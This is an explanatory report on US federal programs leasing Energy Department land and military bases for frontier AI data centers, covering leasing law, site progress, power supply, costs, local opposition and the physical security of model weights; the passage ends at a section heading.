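# Frontier AI Data Centers on Government Sites and State-Secured Compute

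## Why governments offer sites for AI data centers, and the four forms this takes

Since 2025 the United States government has offered private companies land for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers at nuclear weapons sites and national laboratories, around old uranium plants and on military bases. Several allied governments have also offered public land, and some have bought supercomputers and opened them to AI researchers. Governments have two motives for these offers. The first, which takes up most of the official documents, is speed: a state that owns large tracts near power lines and issues many of the permits can help a company build sooner. The second is security. States have long experience guarding sites, which matters if foreign intelligence services want what an AI data center contains.

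### What a frontier cluster is and why it needs gigawatts

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training. A computer uses the current weights to predict what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

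Training an AI model limits where the hardware can go more than running one does. A conversation with a model occupies a few accelerators, the chips that do AI arithmetic, so a company can run copies of one model in many ordinary data centers at once. A large training run spreads a single job over tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results after each step before any can continue, so one failed link can leave thousands of chips idle. Developers can split a run between distant sites, but it is simpler to put the chips together in a training cluster, joined by a very fast network. "Frontier" training means making a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day, so the size of a frontier cluster keeps changing.

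Electricity is the easiest measure of that size. Each current accelerator needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about the output of one large nuclear reactor, can therefore run about half a million accelerators. New chips do more work per watt, but developers have added chips faster than the chips have improved, because models trained with more compute (processing capacity) have kept performing better. Demand for running the models has also grown.

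Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove. Older cooling systems evaporate water and need constant refilling. In a closed-loop system, pumps push a coolant, usually water mixed with propylene glycol, past the chips and out to pipes that fans cool with air, then recirculate it (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026). Cooling also uses electricity. The Army is aiming for a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.15 or less at any data center on its bases, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). At that ratio, the whole facility draws at most 15 percent more electricity than its computers use.

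A July 2025 executive order sets the federal threshold for an AI "data center project" at 100 megawatts of new demand (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The projects on Energy Department land are now far bigger. The one proposed for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, part of the nuclear weapons complex, would take one gigawatt, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The campus for Paducah, Kentucky, would take 1.8 gigawatts. In Ohio, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, broke ground in March 2026 on what the Department of Energy calls a 10-gigawatt data center at its Portsmouth Site.

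These are plans that would take years to complete. Deutscher reports that OpenAI, which has taken a 20-year lease on the Ohio campus, expects the first 800 megawatts of computing there in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032. At two kilowatts per accelerator, those 800 megawatts would support about 400,000 accelerators.

### What there is to steal

The weights of a finished model are a file. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The developer may have needed months and a good part of a gigawatt of power to produce the file, but whoever copies it can run the model on a single well-equipped rack, out of the developer's sight, and can remove its refusals with a little further training. An intelligence service that copied the weights would get a tool for hacking or sifting intercepted messages without paying to develop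 one. It could also study the model for weaknesses, which would be useful if a rival government relies on the same model.

Algorithmic secrets are the know-how behind the weights, including how a developer designs the model, selects and orders its training data, scores the model's attempts at tasks, and keeps a training run on a hundred thousand chips from failing. Some of these secrets fit in a few lines of code or a sentence that an engineer can memorize. They may well be worth more than the weights to a rival state with plenty of chips, because a stolen model falls behind as soon as better ones come out, while better training methods lower the cost of every model the state trains afterwards. A state short of chips would rather have the finished model.

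An intruder could steal model weights, shut a site down or tamper with training. An earlier executive order from January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), includes all three dangers in its definition of "lab-security measures". RAND, an American research organization, defines five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5, should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

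A fence around one training cluster gives only partial protection, because every data center that runs a model holds a copy of its weights, and the secrets are mostly in offices, code repositories and people's heads.

### Speed first, security second

The United States owns a great deal of land, but land is worth little to an AI company without power and permission to build. The Paducah and Portsmouth plants once enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which used so much electricity that the Portsmouth plant in Ohio alone could draw around two gigawatts. The power lines that supplied both plants remained after enrichment stopped. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) recommends Paducah for its transmission capacity, water, fiber connections and open land. The department's *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request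 for Information* describes 16 possible sites as offering quick construction, existing energy infrastructure and fast-track permits for new generation.

It is unclear how much time a government site saves. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) compared 12 military sites with 17 Energy Department sites and concluded that energy is the binding constraint. Nearly every site lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center, so the tenant usually has to supply a power plant too. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as the data center building. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant in Ohio and another $4.2 billion on transmission lines. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that the Army, in its November 2026 offer of land at nine bases, wants power plants, preferably with data centers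 alongside, and will reject proposals for a data center alone.

Federal land can slow a project down, because leasing it is a federal action that triggers environmental review under national law. The National Law Review describes the response to the 2025 offers of base land as mixed, because developers could find comparable private sites and seemed wary of leasing restrictions, reviews and base security rules. Local opposition to data centers has since grown. Cook cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026 in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, a sharp rise in about four months. State and local governments have limited power to regulate on some bases, so a project there may avoid some zoning fights, though it won't avoid all of them. RAND ran a workshop with 14 government and industry participants, and in its scenario local opposition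 and lawsuits at an approved federal site grew into a security problem in their own right.

Protecting models from theft plays little part in the official case for these sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) gives the aims as lower energy costs and power for "the global AI race". In it, Energy Secretary Chris Wright calls the effort "the next Manhattan Project", but he is talking about American leadership and electricity and doesn't mention the original project's secrecy. The Paducah announcement is about construction jobs, electricity bills and tax revenue, and the security it promises is energy security.

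The US government does cite national security, but as a reason to win the AI race. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* argues that the country that leads in AI will control economic development and military power. That is a reason to build as much as possible as soon as possible, but it doesn't address who could steal the resulting systems. President Biden's January 2025 order did give keeping powerful systems from adversaries as a reason to build in the United States. President Trump revoked it in July with the order that now governs the policy, in which the only security condition is a phrase about military land.

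The Army comes closest to an exception. If a developer proposes a data center, the Army's first preference is a facility that can take classified work. But its announcement, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), described a way to "secure long-term energy and Super Intelligence infrastructure", where "secure" meant "obtain". Announcements are a fair guide to what officials want credit for, but the conditions in a lease may be much stricter than they suggest.

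### Four forms of hosting

People use "government site" for arrangements that have little in common beyond a public body somewhere in the chain.

The newest form is a private facility on leased public land. The state keeps ownership of the land, and private companies finance, build and run everything on it. At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, and the utility NextEra Energy will build and own the power supply. The AI company may be only a tenant of the developer, as OpenAI is in Ohio, where SB Energy will own and operate the campus.

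In a second arrangement, the government is the customer. A company builds a data center to the government's rules for classified work, staffs it with people who hold security clearances, and sells computing to agencies. Amazon has done this for US intelligence agencies since 2014, with a Top Secret cloud region that has no connection to the public internet.

Another form is the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility. The standard example is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owns the site, the buildings and the supercomputers. Triad National Security, a company that two universities and the research organization Battelle set up for the purpose, employs the scientists and runs the laboratory under contract.

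The fourth form is the public supercomputer. A state or group of states buys the machine, and researchers and, increasingly, companies apply for time on it. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, belongs to a European Union body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It has about 24,000 accelerators and draws less than 20 megawatts, about one percent of the load planned for Paducah. A machine of that size supports a lot of useful research, but it is far too small to train today's frontier models.

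| Form and example | Land | Building | Chips | Weights | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private facility on leased public land (Paducah) | State | Private developer | Private developer, tenant or their financiers | AI developer | The company, inside whatever perimeter the host site keeps |
| Private facility run to classified standards (Amazon's Top Secret region) | Usually the company | Usually the company | Company | AI developer, which licenses the model to agencies | Cleared staff, under government rules and inspection |
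| Government-owned, contractor-operated facility (Los Alamos) | State | State | State | State for its own models, AI developer for licensed ones | Contract guards under federal rules |
| Public supercomputer (JUPITER) | Public research center | Public research center | Public body | Whoever trains the model | The host center |

The entries describe the usual case, but real projects mix the forms. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which put privately owned weights on state-owned chips. A data center that met the Army's first preference would be a classified facility on leased land. Idaho National Laboratory is a contractor-run federal laboratory and also one of the four places where the Energy Department first chose to invite private data centers. "An AI data center at a national laboratory" can therefore mean either a government-owned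 machine or a private company's building on a plot next door.

Government ownership of the land does little by itself to protect a data center. The Department of Energy, which also looks after nuclear weapons, owns the Paducah site, but that does not mean federal guards or federal rules protect a tenant's model weights from intruders. Any such protection has to come from the lease, the law or the host site's usual practices. The main questions about each arrangement are therefore what security the state supplies, what a company must accept to get it, and how much control over the company the state gains. The answers bear on a larger dispute. Some people expect state-secured sites to concentrate too much power and too many targets in a few places, while others think the same sites would make AI training easier to oversee, and perhaps one day to verify under a treaty.

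## How the Energy Department leases land for AI data centers

The Department of Energy can lease out its land under Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which authorizes it to acquire, hold, lease and sell property. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, that power passed to what became the department, along with the commission's laboratories and weapons plants. The section sets no maximum term and no formula for rent, so the department and the tenant negotiate both. Developers need that flexibility because they borrow heavily and repay over decades. A different statute covers land at department facilities that are closing, and it generally limits the first term to ten years, with an option to renew.

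For AI data centers the department offers long rentals of the land alone, called ground leases.

### From sixteen sites to four

In April 2025 the department published a request for information, which agencies use to learn what companies want before offering them anything. It named 16 sites, most of them national laboratories according to Independent Women's *DOE Exploring Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025). The article, from an advocacy group, describes a possible arrangement in which the tenant would pay rent and provide computing for the laboratory next door in exchange for the land.

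The timetable called for construction at some sites by the end of 2025 and operating data centers by the end of 2027, dates that the Data Center Coalition (DCC), which represents the industry, repeated in its comments to the department. The first deadline left only about eight months to choose sites, find tenants, negotiate leases and clear environmental reviews before construction could begin.

In May 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged officials to put security first when choosing sites, because data centers that train powerful models will attract thieves and saboteurs (CNAS 2025). When the Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina on July 24, 2025, it instead cited their suitability for large data centers, new power plants and other infrastructure. It hoped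 to have private partners by the end of the year.

### What the solicitations offered

A different part of the department ran the competition at almost every site, so the offers varied. Idaho's competition opened first, in September 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) offered about 44,000 acres there and gave priority to projects that brought their own new energy source, such as an advanced reactor or a geothermal plant. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) offered 3,103 acres in ten tracts. Oak Ridge had far less land to offer. Its two tracts cover 95 and 150 acres, and 83 acres of the larger one lie inside the national park that commemorates the Manhattan Project (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The Paducah competition opened in November.

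The financial terms at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River were similar. The tenant builds, runs and eventually decommissions the data center. It must also secure an interconnection agreement, a contract with a utility to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. For Idaho and Oak Ridge, the department stated that applicants would pay all costs. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which covers Oak Ridge, lists technological readiness, financial viability and detailed permitting plans as the criteria for judging bids. The solicitations also contain terms on security and foreign ownership.

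Idaho's terms offered the least, with no department power lines, water rights or fiber, although the department had originally advertised the infrastructure already in place at its sites. A tenant would have to arrange all of these on high desert. The old enrichment plants have more infrastructure. At Portsmouth in Ohio, the developer expects to use the department's existing water system, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). OpenAI expects the local utility's existing equipment to carry most of the campus's first phase.

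### Where each site stood in late 2026

Portsmouth was not among the four sites that the department chose in July 2025, but it has moved fastest.

| Site | Chosen in July 2025? | Developer | Planned data center | Lease | Named AI tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Yes | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Not yet signed in late August 2026 | None |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Yes | Amentum | 1 GW | Negotiations opened in July 2026 | None |
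| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Yes | None; proposals turned down for now | None | None | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Yes | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | No | SB Energy | 10 GW | About 189 acres leased by April 2026 | OpenAI |

In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had selected Brookfield and NextEra for Paducah. NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The gas plants would connect to the public grid rather than supply the campus directly as behind-the-meter power. One electricity cooperative would supply the power wholesale, and another would sell it to the campus. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the contract.

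The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) gives 2032 for the full build-out and says about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts would go to computing, enough for roughly 600,000 of today's accelerators. A Brookfield spokesperson told the Associated Press that about 30 percent of the money would go to the data center and power plant and the rest to servers, chips and other equipment. The Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) reports that Brookfield was still in talks with companies that might use the space. About $70 billion of the total is therefore a forecast of equipment spending for a data center with no announced occupant.

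The department expects to finish cleaning up the 3,550-acre Paducah site in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, which includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. Demolition and decontamination will probably continue beside a developer's data center through several generations of its hardware.

Savannah River is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration selected the engineering contractor Amentum on July 20, 2026, but only to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum proposes about two gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power later. Any agreement still depends on safety and security evaluations and permits. In December 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the site as a future home for data centers.

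Van Brimmer also counts 12 data center projects in development along the river. OpenAI plans one near Savannah, Google one outside Augusta, and Meta one on the South Carolina side. The companies that might use a building at Savannah River are therefore already planning their own data centers nearby, which probably makes it harder for Amentum to find a tenant.

At Oak Ridge, the department received proposals before the December 2025 deadline but turned them down. Ben Williams, a department spokesman, told Pounds in August 2026 that the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The two counties around the site have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, and Williams did not link them to the decision.

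Initial applications for the Idaho site were due in November 2025, with later ones accepted on a rolling basis. The Energy Department does not appear to have announced a chosen developer since then.

### The Portsmouth campus

The Portsmouth plant was on the original list of 16 sites, but the department passed over it in July 2025. The site returned in March 2026 as part of a trade deal. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and part of that money would pay for the $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired power plant that SB Energy plans for its campus.

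In addition to rent, the developer, SB Energy, has committed to pay for faster cleanup of the site, cover the cost of new transmission lines and spend $40 million on local benefits (Department of Energy, 2026). The fact sheet gives no figure for the rent and does not mention computing for a government laboratory, the bargain that officials had floated in 2025. The nearest equivalent is a line in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), which says that the campus "could have dedicated support" for research in fields such as fusion and national security. The lease may or may not include a firmer commitment.

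The lease covers the land in batches. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), an environmental record from April, shows that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased about 189 acres, which the department calls the first batch. The record concerns a site assessment, a survey of contamination already in the ground. Both parties benefit from settling that early, since it affects who pays if someone finds more later.

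Those 189 acres are a small part of the campus. Data Center Frontier reports that one federal permitting page describes about 1,300 acres of private land next to the department's site and another describes about 2,700. OpenAI has said the project spans private land and remediated federal land. Later batches may raise the federal share, but on these figures the biggest AI project that the department presents as a reuse of its land would be mostly on private land. Any conditions in the department's lease would apply directly only to the land it owns.

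OpenAI's commitment took months to appear and still looks incomplete. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*, written about four months after the March groundbreaking, reported that OpenAI had not signed. On August 17 the companies announced a 20-year lease of about eight gigawatts of computing capacity. The next day Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, wrote only that OpenAI "plans to lease" most of the campus. In a draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published in November, OpenAI "is to be the tenant". Deutscher's account of a lease already taken may therefore be slightly premature. OpenAI says that later phases depend on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

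The chipmaker Nvidia, not the federal government, backs OpenAI as tenant for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI became insolvent and defaulted, or failed to pay its rent, the owners would try to relet or sell the affected buildings. If they recovered less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would generally pay the difference, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for anything it spends this way. Nvidia's obligations are capped at $105 billion. The guarantee probably helps the campus get financing more than the federal land does, because lenders mainly worry about whether a young company can pay rent for 20 years.

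### Missed dates and missing tenants

None of the sites met the 2025 timetable. The department selected its partners at Paducah and Savannah River about seven months later than it had hoped. At Portsmouth, officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, but in October Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh said demolition was under way and construction would begin the following year. According to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, he expected the first section to open at the end of 2028 or in 2029. The fastest project is therefore at least a year behind the target for starting operation, and Paducah is due to finish about four years after that target.

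Some of the delay comes from reviews that are still required on federal land. The Portsmouth campus is in FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates agencies' reviews and publishes deadlines for them but waives no environmental law. In July 2026, Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality filing for the project incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives.

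No frontier AI developer has publicly committed to any of the four sites that the department chose in July 2025. Neither Amentum nor Brookfield develops frontier models. OpenAI, at Portsmouth, is the only frontier developer with a named place on any of the department's land for AI data centers. The program has so far mostly attracted firms that build and finance infrastructure, though officials promote it as a way to win the AI race. This mix may change quickly once there is power to sell, since a data center developer that already has buildings and electricity can find a tenant later.

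### RAND's comparison of 31 sites

How soon there is power to sell depends on the site, and RAND has compared the candidates in two reports. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (March 2026) scored 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired plants. The score combined energy supply, the surrounding energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations. Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest scores went to two Texas sites, Stargate (the private campus OpenAI uses) and the Pantex plant, and to the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri.

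None of the sites that the department chose in July 2025 is among those three. The department may have had good reasons. Pantex is where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads, and a construction site with thousands of workers would be awkward to have nearby. But the department chose its sites eight months before RAND published a ranking.

The later study, by Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, also covered the military sites, for 31 locations in all. RAND modeled the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data center at each of them. The model gives the cost as a present value, a single sum that counts future dollars as worth less than today's. The researchers ran it under four scenarios for how the electricity is generated, then changed the size of the data center, the cost of capital and the cooling requirements to see whether the ranking of the sites held.

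No site came first under all conditions, though sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios and several in the Northeast were always near the bottom. The cost of capital matters because a gas plant is fairly cheap to build and expensive to fuel, while a reactor is the reverse. High interest rates therefore favor places with cheap gas, and a site that suits a company with cheap credit may be a poor choice for one that borrows at higher rates.

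RAND recommends that agencies screen sites for energy cost and grid access before inviting bids, and plan the power supply alongside the buildings before awarding a lease. The Energy Department did ask for generation and data centers together, but it left the tenant to obtain the grid connection, which is often the slowest step. The study is about energy and its ranking barely covers security or contaminated ground, so it can't settle which sites are best overall.

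RAND's workshop scenario, in which local opposition and lawsuits grew into a security problem, was a "Day After" exercise. Participants in these exercises work through a future crisis, then return to the present and ask what could have prevented it. Everyone at RAND's workshop came from the federal government or industry, so the exercise shows what insiders consider plausible. It did not estimate how likely the scenario is, and no residents or local officials were there to explain what might have satisfied them. RAND recommended formal guidelines for these partnerships that settle in advance who deals with the community, who carries which risks, who is responsible for security and who pays to remove the buildings.

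In Ohio, 75 percent of 1,000 likely voters opposed building data centers in their own community, according to a Bowling Green State University poll cited by WCPO. Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to limit each data center to 25 megawatts, objects to the size of the Portsmouth campus and to the gas plants that would power it.

Under terms that Pike County published for comment in November 2026, each data center building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay the county, its schools and other local bodies about $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings. It would pay most of that annually, and only for buildings that exist. The first $120 million would be due by September 2029, whether or not any building is running.

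## How AI data centers are leased on military bases

The armed services lease out land under Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, a different law from the one the Energy Department uses. Section 2667 covers land that a military department isn't using but wants to keep. Under an enhanced use lease, which usually lasts decades, a private tenant develops the land and pays the military in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can be construction, repairs or a service such as electricity.

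### From offer to lease

The ordinary lease under Section 2667 is too short for a data center. The statute generally limits leases to five years and lets the military revoke them at will, according to the National Law Review. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force can approve a longer term, or waive the right to revoke, after finding that this would promote national defense or serve the public interest. Any AI project that borrows heavily will need such a finding.

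The secretary must also hold a competition unless the public interest justifies skipping one. The Army starts with a request for proposals and makes a conditional selection, which gives the winner only a period of exclusive negotiation. The two sides then agree on a term sheet and finally sign a lease. For the Army's newest sites, the environmental review must be complete before they sign. A company can therefore appear in Army announcements for a year or more before it has any right to the land.

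### Fort Bliss and Dugway

In a request that closed in February 2026, the Army offered land at four bases: Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway Proving Ground, a remote test site in Utah. Under the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers*, the tenant would design, finance, own and run the data center, then remove it and restore the land. The Army had 50-year leases in mind, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*.

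On March 26, about a month after the deadline, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. It chose CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. It projected that the Fort Bliss data center would start operating in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway one in fiscal 2029. The announcement, U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), included a warning that the deal was "not yet final".

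Fort Bliss is by far the larger project. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, told reporters in April that the first phase would have about 100 megawatts of computing, enough for roughly 50,000 accelerators. He expected the complex to need three gigawatts by 2029. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2.9 gigawatts of total generating capacity, according to WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026). Army officials thought gas turbines were the most likely power source but had not decided who would build them.

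The money reported so far would pay for only a small part of this. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power", 李, 2026), a Chinese financial news article, cites the Financial Times for an investment of about $2 billion in each of the two projects. Brookfield's plans for Paducah come to about $17 billion per gigawatt for the data center and power plant, before any servers or chips. At that price, $2 billion would build about 120 megawatts, close to the first phase at Fort Bliss. The three-gigawatt figure is better read as an ambition for the site than as something Carlyle has agreed to finance.

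Neither company appears to have announced a signed lease. In May the Army and Carlyle were still working toward a term sheet, and the Army hoped to finish the environmental review by the end of 2026. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, published in October, described the data center as planned and noted that the Army had shared little information about it. Fitzgerald had earlier spoken of opening it by the end of 2027, which would fall in fiscal 2028.

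At Dugway, the environmental review had not yet taken place in late August, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe of 134 enrolled members, says the data center would use 500 megawatts and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. The tribe fears for its groundwater, which is its only water supply. The Army says it will design the water and power systems to limit the strain on public utilities, but has not described the technology the data center would use.

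The companies involved build or finance infrastructure, as at most of the Energy Department's sites. Neither Carlyle nor CyrusOne appears to have named an AI developer that would move in.

### Air Force and Interior Department land

The Air Force began offering land before the Army made its two selections but has made less progress. In October 2025 it invited proposals for sites at five bases, which 李 lists as Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. In February 2026 it issued only a request for information from companies about three more bases in Alaska, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*.

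The U.S. Air Force's *Commercial Data Center RFI* described up to 620 acres south of the flightline at Davis-Monthan for a commercial data center of 500 megawatts or more. The Air Force Civil Engineer Center now lists an inquiry about a data center campus there as inactive, though this may mean only that the time for replies has passed. As of August 2026, most of the military's newer offers were still in bidding or evaluation, without contracts. The Air Force does not appear to have announced a data center developer for any of these bases.

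The Interior Department manages more federal land than any other department, much of it open range in the West. According to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*, 17 of the 35 proposals under consideration in October 2026 were for data center campuses and 13 were for broader AI infrastructure. These proposals were at a very early stage. Cook reports that Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, has called for a pause on data centers on public land. A company that builds on open range may get plenty of space, but it would have to create its own perimeter.

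### The Army's offer of nine bases

The Army's next large offer of land for data centers, in November 2026, put power plants first. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) describes an intermediate request in June that sought only power plants.

| | Early 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Army asked for | Data centers | Power plants | Power plants, with data centers optional but preferred |
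| Bases | 4 | 7, all in the eastern US | 9, nationwide |
| First lease term | 50 years | Up to 50 years | 25 years, with possible renewals |
| Result | Conditional selections at 2 bases | Conditional awards at 6 bases | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Two of the nine, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, were in the first request, but the Army selected nobody for them in March. The other seven are Fort Rucker in Alabama, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and three depots: Blue Grass in Kentucky, Tooele in Utah and Sierra in California.

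Most of the plots are much smaller than the one at Fort Bliss, and many have other problems. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* reports that Blue Grass has 358 acres and no water distribution. A 69-kilovolt power line crosses the land, but a line of that voltage typically carries well under a tenth of the power a gigawatt data center needs. Contaminated groundwater restricts drilling at Tooele. Fort Bragg's 385 acres are forested and in an area of high water risk.

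The central condition is that the tenant's plant must supply the base with backup power within one hour of any grid failure and be able to continue for at least 14 days. The June request applied only to outages longer than four hours. The Army now prefers up to 90 days of backup power and will not evaluate a proposal that falls short of the minimum, according to Holland & Knight. The tenant must also pay for whatever the base needs to receive the power, and must prove at least once a year that the system works.

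A data center makes this condition easier to meet, because its power plant would already be running when the grid failed. The plant would disconnect from the grid and power the base directly (islanded operation). The Army also requires automatic load shedding, which cuts off some users so that the rest keep power. The commercial computers, which use far more electricity than the base, would presumably lose power first. An AI developer training a model there would have to be ready to stop and restart.

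The Army will not buy electricity or computing, guarantee loans, or let the tenant use the land as collateral. The main lease terms are not negotiable. Developers must find their own customers. Some of the bases are in states where a single utility generates and sells the power, so a developer there may need that utility's cooperation to sell electricity. Before disturbing the ground, the tenant must also post a bond or letter of credit large enough to pay for removing the buildings.

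Demanding terms like these may deter the developers who found base land unattractive in 2025. According to the National Law Review, the case for base land is stronger now because local resistance has made private sites harder to find. The Army still requires anyone proposing a data center on a base to assess likely local opposition and explain how they would respond.

### What the military would receive

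The rent must be worth at least the land's fair market value. DefenseScoop reports that the Army wanted to "maximize" its financial return from the first four sites, but 李 describes a swap in which developers pay nothing for the land and the Army gets computing capacity. Both accounts could be right, because the law allows a tenant to pay the full rent in services. The Army has not published the rent for either project or how much computing it would get per acre, so it is impossible to judge whether the Army would get a good price.

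At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. Major General Curtis Taylor, the base's commander, said the military's portion might hold, for example, the database of every soldier's pay and entitlements. Army officials also mentioned drone warfare and targeting. These uses need far less computing than frontier training, though the Army could ask for more as its plans develop.

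Leasing does not seem to cover the military's own needs. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked for another $30 billion to build hyperscale data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). The nine-base offer does not guarantee the Army any computing. It would require only backup power from every tenant, as part of the rent.

### Whether the base protects its tenant

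Taylor also argued that the advantage of putting data centers on bases is that the military has to protect its servers. A base has a fence, guarded gates and armed police, which an ordinary business park lacks. How much protection a tenant gets from them depends on where on the base it builds and what the military has agreed to do.

Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll on May 21, 2026, objecting that the proposed site at Fort Bliss was beside the fence line and close to homes. Escobar (2026) also reported that Army representatives had told her the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments were incomplete. These assessments examine who might attack a site and what barriers, guards or layout changes would stop them. The Army had chosen the plot at least two months before her letter. Guards and barriers can be added later, but it is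 hard to increase the distance between a building and a public road once construction starts.

Escobar had asked about sites deeper inside the base. The Army answered that building there could interfere with training and testing, which she found hard to accept on a base larger than Rhode Island. She has an interest in moving the project because her constituents live next to it, and much of her letter is about water, electricity and public consultation. But the Army itself admitted that the assessments were unfinished. WTOP News also reported a matching location, near the junction of a highway loop and a main avenue, just east of an immigration detention camp.

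Escobar asked for a classified briefing on the threats and the planned defenses. The Army does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have briefed her privately and may have finished the assessments since.

If the military's portion of the building is to be "more secure", Carlyle's larger commercial portion will presumably have weaker protection. An AI company that rented space there for its model weights would share the outer fence with the Army but would probably have to arrange most of the security around its own servers.

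Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, added a security provision to the House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill that would bar Chinese-built components from data centers on bases. The Army called this an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital, Mother Jones reports. The Army has a point, because Chinese factories make parts for many ordinary electrical products and a complete ban could stop construction. Its own request in November was narrower, excluding prohibited foreign entities from the supply chain.

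If an attack succeeded, the owner would probably bear much of the loss. The National Law Review lists limits on the government's ability to indemnify (promise to compensate) developers as one difference between building on a base and building on private land.

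## The security and access conditions attached to federal land

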